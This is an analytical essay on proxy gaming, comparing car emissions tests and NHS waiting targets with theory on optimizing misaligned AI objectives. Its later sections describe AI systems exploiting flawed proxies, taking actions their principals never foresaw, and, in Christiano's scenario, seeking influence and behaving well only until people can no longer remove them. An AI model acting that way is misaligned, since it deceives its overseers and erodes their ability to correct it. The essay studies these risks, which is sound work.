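In September 2017 the EU began to introduce the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a new test designed to resemble real driving more closely. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compared both the old and new tests with German drivers' fuel logs. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one.

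The gap may return after any test is repaired, including an AI benchmark whose designers have closed its loopholes. An earlier ICCT analysis of more than 160,000 German cars found that the gap between official and road emissions had grown to 14% by 2022. Official emissions had fallen by 7.3% since 2018 and road emissions by only 2.3%, as Clean Energy Wire (2024) reported. Díaz and colleagues' newer analysis, which changed some methods, gives a lower figure of 11% to 12% for cars registered from 2021 to 2023, and no further growth in 2024. The gap seems to have grown again, but more slowly than the earlier figures suggested and from a much lower starting point.

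Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance. These records are a far better source than volunteers' logs. Using data from about 7.8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 18% for conventional cars (including ordinary hybrids) registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The gap is larger than in the German logs, probably because the meters cover company cars as well as private ones. The one-point rise is less certain than the size of the gap, since only 13% of the conventional cars registered in 2023 had reported data.

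The gap is much wider for plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol or diesel engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains. Their road emissions were 265% above the official value for cars registered in 2021 and 401% above it for those registered in 2023. In the newest EU data, cars registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams on the road and 24 in the test, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

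The main cause is the share of driving that regulators assume happens on battery charge, called the utility factor. The official value is an average of the car's emissions when it is using up its battery charge and when the battery is flat, weighted by that share. By T&E's figures, the official share for 2021 to 2023 was 84% and the real share was 27%.

If a plug-in hybrid emits 170 grams with a flat battery and nothing otherwise, the official share gives 0.16 × 170, or about 27 grams. The real share gives 0.73 × 170, or about 124 grams. T&E also reports that these cars emit 68 grams even in electric mode, because the motor is often too weak and the engine starts. Including those emissions brings the total to about 142 grams, close to what the meters record.

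A carmaker can benefit from this without tampering with anything. Even if the laboratory measures both modes correctly, the certified figure will be wrong by a factor of five because drivers charge their cars less often than the formula implies.

The meters at least let regulators notice and correct such errors. The EU lowered the utility factor in 2025 and planned to correct it again in 2027. In 2026 the carmakers' association was lobbying to cancel the 2027 correction, and a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending future ones, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). As in Colombia, those who benefit from a weak check have a reason to keep it weak, though the carmakers' lobbying is legal and public.

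Cars with engines have made little progress under the better test. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 the official emissions of new cars, excluding fully electric ones, fell by 16%, while their road emissions fell by 1%. Most of the official fall therefore didn't occur on the road, much as under the old test.

### Higher stakes or better engineers?

Carmakers' engineers searched a technical rulebook for ways to improve a score, which is closer to what an AI optimizer does than anything the Colombian soldiers did. It would be useful to know whether the gap grew because the stakes rose or because the engineers got better at the test.

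This is hard to settle because gaming increases both when the reward for it rises and when it gets easier, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's scoring model, and it gets easier as engineers find simpler methods. In Europe, the stakes rose during the same years that engineers were gaining experience.

The timing suggests that the gap depended on the stakes. Carmakers had used the same test for roughly a decade before it affected fines or CO2 taxes, and the gap was small during that time. The gap also levelled off after 2015, when companies had met one target and the next was several years away, though engineers presumably still knew how to exploit the test. Tietge and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the plateau, including closer scrutiny after the Volkswagen scandal and fewer new models. They also suggest that carmakers may have run out of flexibilities to exploit, which would mean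 the plateau came from a limit on search.

In the Dutch data, the gap fell from 46% to 41% between 2015 and 2016, as the government phased out tax breaks for cars with low official values. The gap probably fell because buyers stopped rushing to register the cars with the lowest official values, which also had the largest gaps, rather than because carmakers gamed the test less once they had less to gain.

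The evidence that engineers learned new tricks over time is weaker than it looks. The gap for a given model tended to jump when the carmaker redesigned it, then stay level until the next redesign. Applying new tricks to each generation would produce this pattern, but a redesigned car also needs a new certificate, so the jumps would appear even if the engineers had known every trick from the start. The Volkswagen Golf's gap rose steeply after a redesign reached the market in 2009, while that of the Škoda Octavia, from the same group, caught up only with its new generation in 2013. The group presumably had the knowledge four years earlier but had to wait for the Octavia's redesign to use it.

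Higher stakes could also increase carmakers' search power, because companies could assign more engineers to the test once a gram was worth more. Techniques for preparing one test car work on most others, so a large company could spread the cost over millions of sales. Findings about stakes in companies may therefore include some effect of search power, unlike findings about individual soldiers. The European record has no period in which search power alone increased.

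Plug-in hybrids are the closest example in this case of a new way to score well, and they produced by far the largest gap. In the Dutch fuel-card data, they exceeded their official values under the old test by 221%, while other cars exceeded theirs by 25% to 30%. Regulators anticipated these cars and wrote a formula for them, but it still overstated the electric share by a factor of three.

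## England's hospital waiting-time targets: heavy pressure with mixed results

In Colombia and in the European car test, the gap between the proxy and the true goal grew as the stakes rose. English hospitals came under heavy pressure of the same kind in the 2000s, when the government set targets to cut waiting times. Some hospitals falsified records, and some patients suffered serious harm. But waiting times fell, and the two main studies found no overall rise in deaths. One of the studies credits a target with saving thousands of lives a year.

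### Targets and terror

The National Health Service (NHS) provides most health care in the UK and doesn't charge patients for hospital treatment. In 2000 the government announced a series of limits on how long patients in England could wait for elective (non-emergency) treatment after a specialist put them on the waiting list. The limit was 18 months in March 2001 and six months by December 2005. By 2008 it was 18 weeks, according to OHE, a health economics research organization.

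Another target required hospitals, from December 2004, to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of accident and emergency (A&E) patients within four hours of arrival. The government relaxed this to 95% in November 2010.

From 2001 the government also published a star rating for each NHS trust, an organization that runs hospitals or other services such as ambulances. Managers could lose their jobs if their trust did badly, and successful trusts gained more autonomy. Critics called the regime "targets and terror". Hospitals later faced fines too. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed too long, more than twice what it earned from an average A&E patient.

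Reported performance improved quickly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of A&E patients staying more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for elective treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

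### What hospitals did to meet the targets

Bevan and Hood doubted that all of this improvement was real. According to official figures, 96% of patients got through A&E within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had.

Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to meet an eight-minute target. Some A&E departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. A separate rule required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some complied by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists.

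The clearest harm from what the targets left out happened in an eye department. A hospital met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, probably an undercount.

The most notorious case is Stafford Hospital, where hundreds of patients and relatives described appalling care between 2005 and 2009. The barrister Robert Francis led an inquiry, and his report, *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010), describes patients left in soiled sheets, or with food and water out of reach. An emergency doctor told Francis that managers regularly warned nurses they could lose their jobs over breaches of the four-hour rule, and that nurses came out of those meetings crying. Senior nurses pressed junior doctors to decide quickly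 about patients who were close to the limit. Francis found persuasive evidence that the pressure also led to attempts to fabricate records.

The four-hour target was only one cause of the poor care. The hospital had too few nurses and A&E consultants, and it cut staff further when the trust had to save £10 million. Many of the worst accounts came from ordinary wards, where the target mattered only indirectly, for example through pressure to free beds for A&E patients. Financial balance was a target too, and managers could lose their jobs for missing it, so the cuts were also related to pressure. The inquiry can't show how much better the care would have been without the four-hour target.

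### Comparing England with Scotland

England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. Scotland did not adopt the English regime, so economists could use it as a comparison. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how each country changed between the late 1990s and the period from 2000 to early 2004. The targets appear to have cut the average elective wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait (longer than 90% of patients waited) by 55 days.

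Much of this difference arose because Scottish waits got longer, so the estimate depends on the assumption that English waits would have done the same without the targets. Waits also lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland, which makes the assumption more believable. An earlier paper by the same team, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found a difference in the same direction whichever data were used, though its size varied.

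Hospitals could have reached the target by treating fewer emergency patients or by sending elective patients home early. The researchers found no sign of either, and elective admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland. They did not estimate the cost of the gains. The NHS was receiving extra money at the time, but the effect on waiting times remained after adjusting for spending.

Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and deaths after heart attacks by 2.1 points. Heart attack patients are emergencies and don't join an elective waiting list, so the waiting targets should get little credit for the fall in heart attack deaths, and something else was probably improving in England.

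The same paper contains a dose-response test. For each English hospital and quarter, the researchers measured pressure as the share of patients on the list who would breach the limit unless treated within three months. This share varied widely. When it rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1%. Suspensions, which stop the clock for patients who are supposedly unready for treatment, rose by about 2%, and removals from the list rose by nearly 3%. More pressure therefore produced both more real work and more manipulation, as in the simplified model of the Colombian army. None of the six death rates the researchers examined rose significantly with pressure.

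That finding has limits. For heart attack patients, the estimate was 5.7 extra deaths per 10,000 for each point of pressure, with a standard error of 4.1, so the data are also compatible with a real increase. The death rates also cover only patients the hospital treated, so they leave out anyone whom managers removed from the list and who then got no treatment.

Waiting can also move to a stage that nobody counts. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) summarizes a study by Marques and colleagues of English hospitals between 2006 and 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but the total time patients spent waiting in hospital care did not, because patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in tests and preparation before joining the list. The study covers later years with tighter limits, so it doesn't overturn the comparison with Scotland, but it suggests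 that the gains became less real as the government tightened the limits.

### What a spike at four hours can show

The four-hour target is harder to evaluate because it applied to every English hospital at once and nobody had collected systematic data on A&E waits beforehand. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) addresses this by examining how long patients stayed in 24.7 million visits to 184 A&E departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The distribution of stay lengths has a large spike just before four hours and a shortfall just after. No medical reason explains a spike at that point, so the target must have caused it.

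Using a method called a bunching estimator, the researchers set aside the part of the graph that the target could have distorted, from three hours to about six hours and 40 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to the rest and used it to fill in the gap. They chose the end of the gap so that the number of extra patients before four hours equalled the number missing after it. The filled-in curve estimates how long patients would have stayed without the deadline. By this estimate, the target shortened stays by 21 minutes on average for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours.

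Estimating the effect on deaths takes another step, because patients who need longer in A&E tend to be sicker. Moving them forward changes the mix of people who leave before four hours, even if it doesn't affect their health. Suppose, as an invented example, that without the target 3% of patients who leave before four hours and 4% of those who leave later would die within a month. If patients moved forward make up a quarter of those who now leave early, we would expect a death rate in that early group of 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 4%, or 3.25%, if the target had no effect on health. If the actual rate is 2.85%, the target has apparently prevented 0.4 deaths per hundred patients who leave early.

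Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) found that the four-hour target reduced deaths within 30 days by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, the same percentage as in an earlier draft. They calculate that about 17,800 people in 2012/13 survived for at least a month because of the target. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, which summarizes an earlier draft, estimates that around 15,000 fewer people died within a year.

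The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, raising the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions brought no detectable increase in treatment, so many were probably made only to meet the target. They raised the cost of care over 30 days by about 5%. Even so, the cost per extra year of life was about $43,000, close to the top of the range the NHS normally accepts for new treatments.

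This result assumes that doctors did not choose healthier patients to hurry. If they had, the death rate before four hours would have fallen without anybody benefiting. The researchers checked this using patient characteristics that the target could not have changed. Age and arrival by ambulance showed no sign of selection, and the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Deaths fell most for conditions such as strokes and sepsis, where speed matters, and cancer deaths did not change. Doctors may still have chosen patients based on something that the records leave out.

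A later study of more than five million patients also links longer waits to more deaths, but it gives some reason to think that the 14% is too high. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports that the study found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed for six to eight hours. That is about 1.2 extra deaths per hundred patients, whereas Gruber and colleagues attribute 0.4 fewer deaths per hundred to an average saving of 21 minutes.

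The bunching method estimates what would happen if the deadline disappeared while staffing and computer systems stayed the same, so it can't evaluate the whole policy. It also misses harm that occurs before the clock starts, such as harm to patients waiting in ambulances outside.

### Why pressure did not simply produce more harm

The four-hour target seems to have worked mainly because its proxy stayed close to what patients needed. A hospital can get a patient out of A&E sooner by starting treatment sooner, which improves the chance of survival for many serious conditions. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used the evidence on delays to argue against abolishing the target. Some proxies in AI experiments also stay aligned with the true goal under strong optimization. By contrast, a higher body count in Colombia did not improve security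 if the dead were civilians. The benefit of a waiting-time target can be narrow, as in the eye department, where seeing new patients sooner helped them but was disastrous for those whose follow-ups the hospital postponed.

Professional norms probably helped too. Doctors and nurses want their patients to live, which limits what they will do to meet a target. Gruber and colleagues found that when several patients were close to the four-hour limit, staff slowed down the care of some new arrivals, but only those who were likely to need a long stay. Departments also kept the same priorities between severe and mild cases at busy times, when the target was hardest to meet. Another possible explanation is that staff had little opportunity to choose between patients, because a typical department had only three or four approaching the limit at any time.

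Propper and colleagues suggest that the targets may have worked as a shared mission, because almost everyone agreed that waits were too long. They also point out that the government announced the limits years ahead and provided extra money, so hospitals could reorganize instead of improvising.

Norms of honesty can weaken under pressure. Bevan and Hood divide health workers into "saints", who report their own failures, "honest triers", who don't volunteer their failures but don't manipulate the data, "reactive gamers", who share the government's goals but game the target when they can, and "rational maniacs", who reject those goals and hide what they do. They worry that honest people who watch gamers win will start gaming. Stafford fits this fairly well. Many staff there raised concerns, managers ignored them, and one nurse told Francis that the pressure led to lying. An AI system would have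 such norms only if its training had produced them, and they might also weaken under pressure.

A third possible explanation, that somebody was monitoring the other outcomes, is mostly wrong for England. The star ratings drew on about 50 measures, but Bevan and Hood argue that these measures missed the most important aspects of quality, and that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor service. No one systematically audited the data behind the ratings. Death rates did prompt the first investigation of Stafford, but only years after the problems began.

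### Why famous failures mislead

Anyone who knew only about Stafford would conclude that waiting-time targets kill people. This conclusion influenced policy. Hansard's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010) records the Health Secretary, Andrew Lansley, citing the scandal as a reason to scrap such targets. Francis had been more careful, declining to say whether the trust was unique. The inquiry's main purpose was to hear from people who had suffered poor care, so it was well suited to finding out what went wrong at Stafford but poorly suited to finding out how common such failures were.

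Collections of cautionary tales have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose governments run 100 target programmes, and harm grows with pressure in 20 of them. If 10 of those 20 become famous, but only four of the other 80 do, harm will have grown with pressure in 71% of the programmes people remember, compared with 20% of all programmes. Colombia's murders and Volkswagen's software are well known because they were scandals, so we can't treat them as a random sample.

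Failures can also stay hidden. Bevan and Hood describe the evidence of gaming in the NHS as "largely serendipitous and haphazard", because it came from scattered inquiries and anecdotes. A hospital that manipulated its figures without being caught may still count as a success. Published evaluations are also not a random sample, since economists choose programmes they can study and surprising results attract attention.

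Famous failures are still useful evidence of what can happen and how. If a single failure would be catastrophic, knowing that it is possible may be enough to justify precautions. But to estimate how often harm rises with pressure, researchers would need to choose which programmes to study before knowing how they turned out. They could start with the complete list of performance targets that the British Treasury attached to departments' budgets from 1998, including any that ministers quietly dropped.

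For each target, researchers would need a measure of pressure that varies between places or over time, like the one Propper and colleagues built for hospitals. They would have to decide in advance which omitted variables to check, and get the data from people whose jobs did not depend on what it showed. The data would have to cover people who drop out of the official figures, such as patients removed from a waiting list. Researchers would also have to give programmes in which nothing went wrong as much weight as the scandals.

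Even a sample like this would mostly show the effect of higher stakes. The English hospital data, like the data from Colombia and the car test, include no case where only search power increased.

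## Does theory predict more harm from a more capable agent?

Human-run programmes offer little evidence on search power, so predictions about more capable agents must rest partly on theory. Economists have long studied delegation to agents with different interests and have found little reason to fear clever ones. AI researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, an optimizer that pushes an incomplete proxy far enough will sacrifice everything the proxy leaves out. These conclusions seem to conflict, but each depends on assumptions about what the agent can do.

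### Christiano and Hanson

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep whichever works, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead to the vote. Neither method helps Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether advice on that question was good.

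People already find measurable goals easier to pursue, and machine learning adds the ability to try a huge number of strategies. Christiano expected that companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and that police forces would reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. People would repair the proxies until the system became too complicated for them to follow. In a second part of the scenario, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well only until people can no longer remove them.

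In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano's scenario does not fit the large economic literature on agents. In that literature, a *principal* pays an *agent* to act on the principal's behalf. Because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can collect *agency rents*, which are earnings beyond what the work requires, and the principal may get less of what they want. Hanson found it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so a principal who gets twice as much done loses about twice as much and is still better off. In Christiano's scenario, as Hanson read it, the losses grow so much faster than the gains that people end up worse off than before.

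Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who can easily coordinate. According to Hanson, economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and the losses from delegation are usually modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old who has inherited a fortune or a kingdom and needs people to manage it. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable managers, and Hanson suspected the child would do better.

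A perfectly rational agent in these models never makes a mistake in choosing among the actions the economist has listed, but it cannot add to the list. In the multitasking model of Colombia's army, for example, an officer can only choose how much effort to put into each of two kinds of killing.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

In 2020, after consulting several economists, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered Hanson mainly by pointing out that in nearly all models of delegation, the principal knows every action the agent could take, but may not see which one it takes. In most of the AI accidents that worry people, the principal does not know all the actions available to the agent. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the models exclude this danger by assumption, so the modest losses in those models are not evidence against it.

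The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example in which someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine develops a catalyst that does so quickly, but the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. The person who gave the instruction would have ruled this out if they had known it was possible.

Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the agent is more capable than the principal. They searched widely and asked specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a company that designs contracts to exploit its customers' mistakes.

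A few economists have added unforeseen actions to their models. In one such model, an employer does not know that a worker can improve this year's results by harming the firm's future. The worker does so, and the employer loses. Carlier and Davidson thought that we learn little from models like this, because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. We need to know whether the assumption is true of AI, and we cannot learn that from a model that starts from it.

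Hanson was not persuaded. He argued that real employers are unaware of a great deal, and that if economists' models had failed badly by leaving this out, someone would have had a strong incentive to include it. He added that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is different should either explain why people will be so much less aware of an AI system's options than of a human agent's, or build models that include this unawareness. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the accident scenario requires unawareness on a very different scale, and that this departure from past experience counts against the scenario. But they thought a sudden and very large gap in intelligence would produce such unawareness fairly naturally.

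Hanson's rejoinder works well for ordinary unawareness. The human-run programmes fit that case, since EU law banned defeat devices before Volkswagen used them, and an informed overseer could have named the Colombian army's crime in advance. The rejoinder works less well for an agent that can search far more widely than its principal, because economists have had few such agents to study, so the absence of alarming results in the literature is weak evidence either way.

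Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano and learned that the scenario did not require unusually large agency rents. AI systems would collect ordinary rents and gradually accumulate more influence than people have. Models of delegation estimate the size of the rents but don't cover what agents later do with them. In this scenario, people could become richer and still lose control of their future.

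### Enforcement and the historical record

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson's example of the rich child with real cases. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to Richard III, who was supposed to be protecting him. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts and rivals can punish, and that most of the literature no longer applies if nobody can punish a powerful AI system.

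The point about punishment is good, but the examples are weaker than they look. Armstrong added that advisers have deposed many adult rulers too. One reader pointed out that child rulers must have lost their thrones more often than adults did for the examples to be evidence that a gap in ability makes delegation more dangerous. A list of deposed children has the same problem as a list of famous target failures.

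Carlier and Davidson agreed that most models assume enforceable contracts. They thought this assumption was reasonable while AI systems are about as capable as people, or while other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They thought it was unreasonable if AI becomes too powerful for human institutions to restrain. They added that people would promptly stop using agents they could not hold to a contract. That would help only if people noticed the problem in time and could still stop using the agents.

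Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, raised a different objection to the first part of Christiano's scenario. He pointed out that since the industrial revolution, people have used more and more proxies and optimized them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This counts against any theory that optimizing a proxy normally ends in disaster. But it does not show that the proxies caused the improvement, and during this period people could usually see what an optimizer recommended before acting on it.

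The mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast method for solving a large class of optimization problems, and later used it to plan a diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. The optimizer was powerful and the specification was badly flawed, but no harm followed because a person checked each diet before following it. An AI agent that acts on its own plans may not give anyone the chance to check them first.

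### A theorem about what the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the best-known mathematical result on this subject. It describes the world by *L* attributes that people care about. True value rises with each attribute, but each one uses up some of a limited budget. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The proxy covers only some of the attributes and rises with each one it covers. A robot changes the world step by step and eventually raises the proxy to its maximum.

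The theorem is that if this process settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If one of these attributes were still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the proxy does cover. That would raise the proxy, so the earlier state could not have had the highest proxy value.

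Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two of the four the proxy includes.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes for the same budget. An omitted variable is at risk when sacrificing it helps raise the proxy, so the argument fails if the two rise together for physical or medical reasons. In the English A&E departments, for example, treating patients sooner both shortened waits and improved survival, and letting patients die would not obviously have shortened anyone's wait.

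An attribute can fall to its minimum without lowering true value. Suppose true value is *x* + 2*y*, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, neither can be negative, and the proxy is *y*. Maximizing the proxy drives *x* to zero, but it also maximizes true value, because each unit of *x* is worth less than the unit of *y* that replaces it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore proved a second theorem about when the outcome is bad. Its main condition is *compactness*, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that either requires more resources than are available or is worse than any standard you set. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound, fully optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true value below any level you name.

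*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses another way for a small flaw in a proxy to become a large one, in which the proxy gives a little credit for reaching a stage that matters only as a means to the real goal. For example, reaching the goal might be worth 100 points but take 1,000 steps each time, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives five points for every step spent at the intermediate stage, an agent that stays there earns 50 times as much as one that pursues the goal, so a sufficiently good optimizer will never leave.

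### Neth's two-feature example

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that maximizing a proxy drives the omitted features to their minimum but criticizes compactness as an explanation of the harm. Neth's main example has two features, say happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True value is x + y. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can be negative. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone.

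An optimizer that maximizes *x* ends with y = 0. That leaves 2ˣ = 19, so *x* and true value are both about 4.25. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Whether the optimizer makes things worse depends on the starting point. True value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the features start at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if they start at (2, 2).

The table below shows one possible path between those endpoints, assuming that the optimizer leaves *y* unchanged until it has used up the budget and then gives up only as much *y* as it must.

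| Stage | (x, y) from (3, 3) | True value | (x, y) from (2, 2) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Budget used up | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| *y* reduced to 1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

On this route, true value rises and then falls from both starting points. Once the budget is used up, each further reduction in *y* raises *x* by less. Reducing *y* from 2 to 1 raises *x* by 0.17, and reducing it from 1 to 0 raises *x* by only 0.08. Even from (2, 2), where full optimization beats doing nothing, stopping when the budget ran out would have been much better.

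The example satisfies compactness, yet an optimizer starting from (2, 2) makes the world slightly better. Neth attributes this to the lower bound on *y*. If *y* could fall to −10, the optimizer would lower it that far to raise *x* from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would be about −5.7. Given compactness, then, proxy optimization would be harmful if the omitted features could fall far enough, but they may not be able to.

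Neth also objects that requiring compactness excludes too many cases. Compactness cannot hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, because then some standard is so low that every feasible state meets it. But proxies can obviously fail even when the worst outcome is only finitely bad.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. When it holds, maximizing the proxy never produces the best outcome. In the example, *y* is 3.32 in the best state, so the condition holds from either starting point.

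*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition that compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The best state with no beauty is worth 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

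The two conditions correspond to two measures of loss. The optimizer in the example loses about 2.4 relative to the best possible outcome. Relative to its starting point, it loses 1.75 if it starts at (3, 3) and gains 0.25 if it starts at (2, 2). By Neth's reasoning, it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 to learn the true value and maximize that instead, if anyone could.

Actual Balance is a better guide than compactness because people can judge case by case whether it holds. It holds when the present is better than any world in which the omitted variable has collapsed, which Neth thinks is often true. A university department that maximizes its number of publications can tolerate some loss of significance per paper, but no number of papers would make up for all of them being trivial. The condition is less likely to hold when things are already bad. English hospitals had very long waiting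 lists in 2000, so they may have been closer to (2, 2) than to (3, 3), which would help explain why a crude target did some good.

### No rate, and no measure of capability

These results describe where optimization ends up if it continues long enough, but not how long that takes or how much harm occurs along the way. Neth says they imply nothing about speed without further assumptions about the path.

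True value can follow many different paths as a robot optimizes a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small enough improvements in the proxy also improve true value if the robot wastes nothing and the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most. Without the assumption about waste, the robot could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and true value would fall from the start.

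Garfinkel's two centuries of improvement therefore do not refute the theorem, since a long rise from 4 to 6 comes before the fall when starting from (2, 2). But the theorem is also less useful as a forecast, because no period of good results, however long, could count against it.

The theorem also contains no measure of capability, since the robot reaches the maximum. To predict how much harm a more capable agent would do, we have to assume something about what capability changes, and different assumptions give different predictions.

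If a more capable agent gets closer to the maximum within the same budget, more capability would mean more harm, at least beyond the peak. In the example, a weak optimizer starting from (3, 3) might stop at 6.58 and leave everyone better off, while a stronger one would continue to 4.25.

A more capable agent might instead get more out of the same resources, which amounts to a larger budget. If the budget rises from 20 to 65, maximizing the proxy gives x = 6 and y = 0. True value is then 6, the same as at the starting point of (3, 3), and any larger budget makes people better off than they were at the start. The loss relative to the best possible outcome also grows, from about 2.4 to 4.0. This is close to Hanson's picture, in which the agent's failings cause larger losses but people still end up better off. That result depends on enough happiness making up for having no beauty. If true value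 were x × y, it would be zero whenever y was zero, and no budget could make people better off.

The agent might also find a way to push an omitted variable below what everyone assumed was its minimum. If *y* can fall to −2, the optimizer that starts from (2, 2) ends with a true value of about 2.3, well below the original 4. This is a mathematical version of Carlier and Davidson's unforeseen action. The principal had correctly calculated a small gain for the actions on its list, but this action was not on the list. A verified bound on an AI system is in effect an attempt to guarantee such a minimum.

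Theory therefore predicts more harm from a more capable agent only under two conditions. The extra capability must go mainly into pushing a fixed proxy to its maximum or finding new ways to sacrifice things nobody measured, and gains elsewhere must be too small to make up for the resulting losses. A theorem can't establish whether these conditions hold for a particular agent and target.

### One mechanism in institutions, brains and machines?

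*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that proxies fail for the same reason everywhere. If so, the record of human institutions might be good evidence about AI even without a theory of capability. The paper opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials fought a rat infestation by paying a bounty for each tail. People cut off the tails and apparently let the rats go to breed, and some started rat farms.

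According to John and colleagues, a pressure that drives the proxy away from the goal arises under two conditions. Something must reward or select agents according to the proxy, and there must be ways to raise the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well. Nobody has to intend the divergence. The brain, for example, uses dopamine as a rough signal of how valuable an action is. Addictive drugs raise the signal directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking them. John and colleagues place AI systems that exploit a flawed objective in the same category.

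They claim only that there is pressure towards proxy failure, which other forces may hold back. For example, a company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt, and some signals in nature are so closely tied to what they indicate that animals cannot fake them. They also expect proxies to fail more often in more complex systems, because there are more ways to satisfy the proxy, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

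In one of the 20 commentaries published with the article, the psychologists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers argue that the account misses an important difference between people and machines. A child who is told to put the tablet down may place it on a table and keep watching. The child knew what the parent meant and chose to misunderstand. Most machines, they write, do not infer the goal behind their objective, so they have nothing to misunderstand. Adding "you know what I mean" can therefore close a loophole for a child, but not for a machine that only optimizes a given function.

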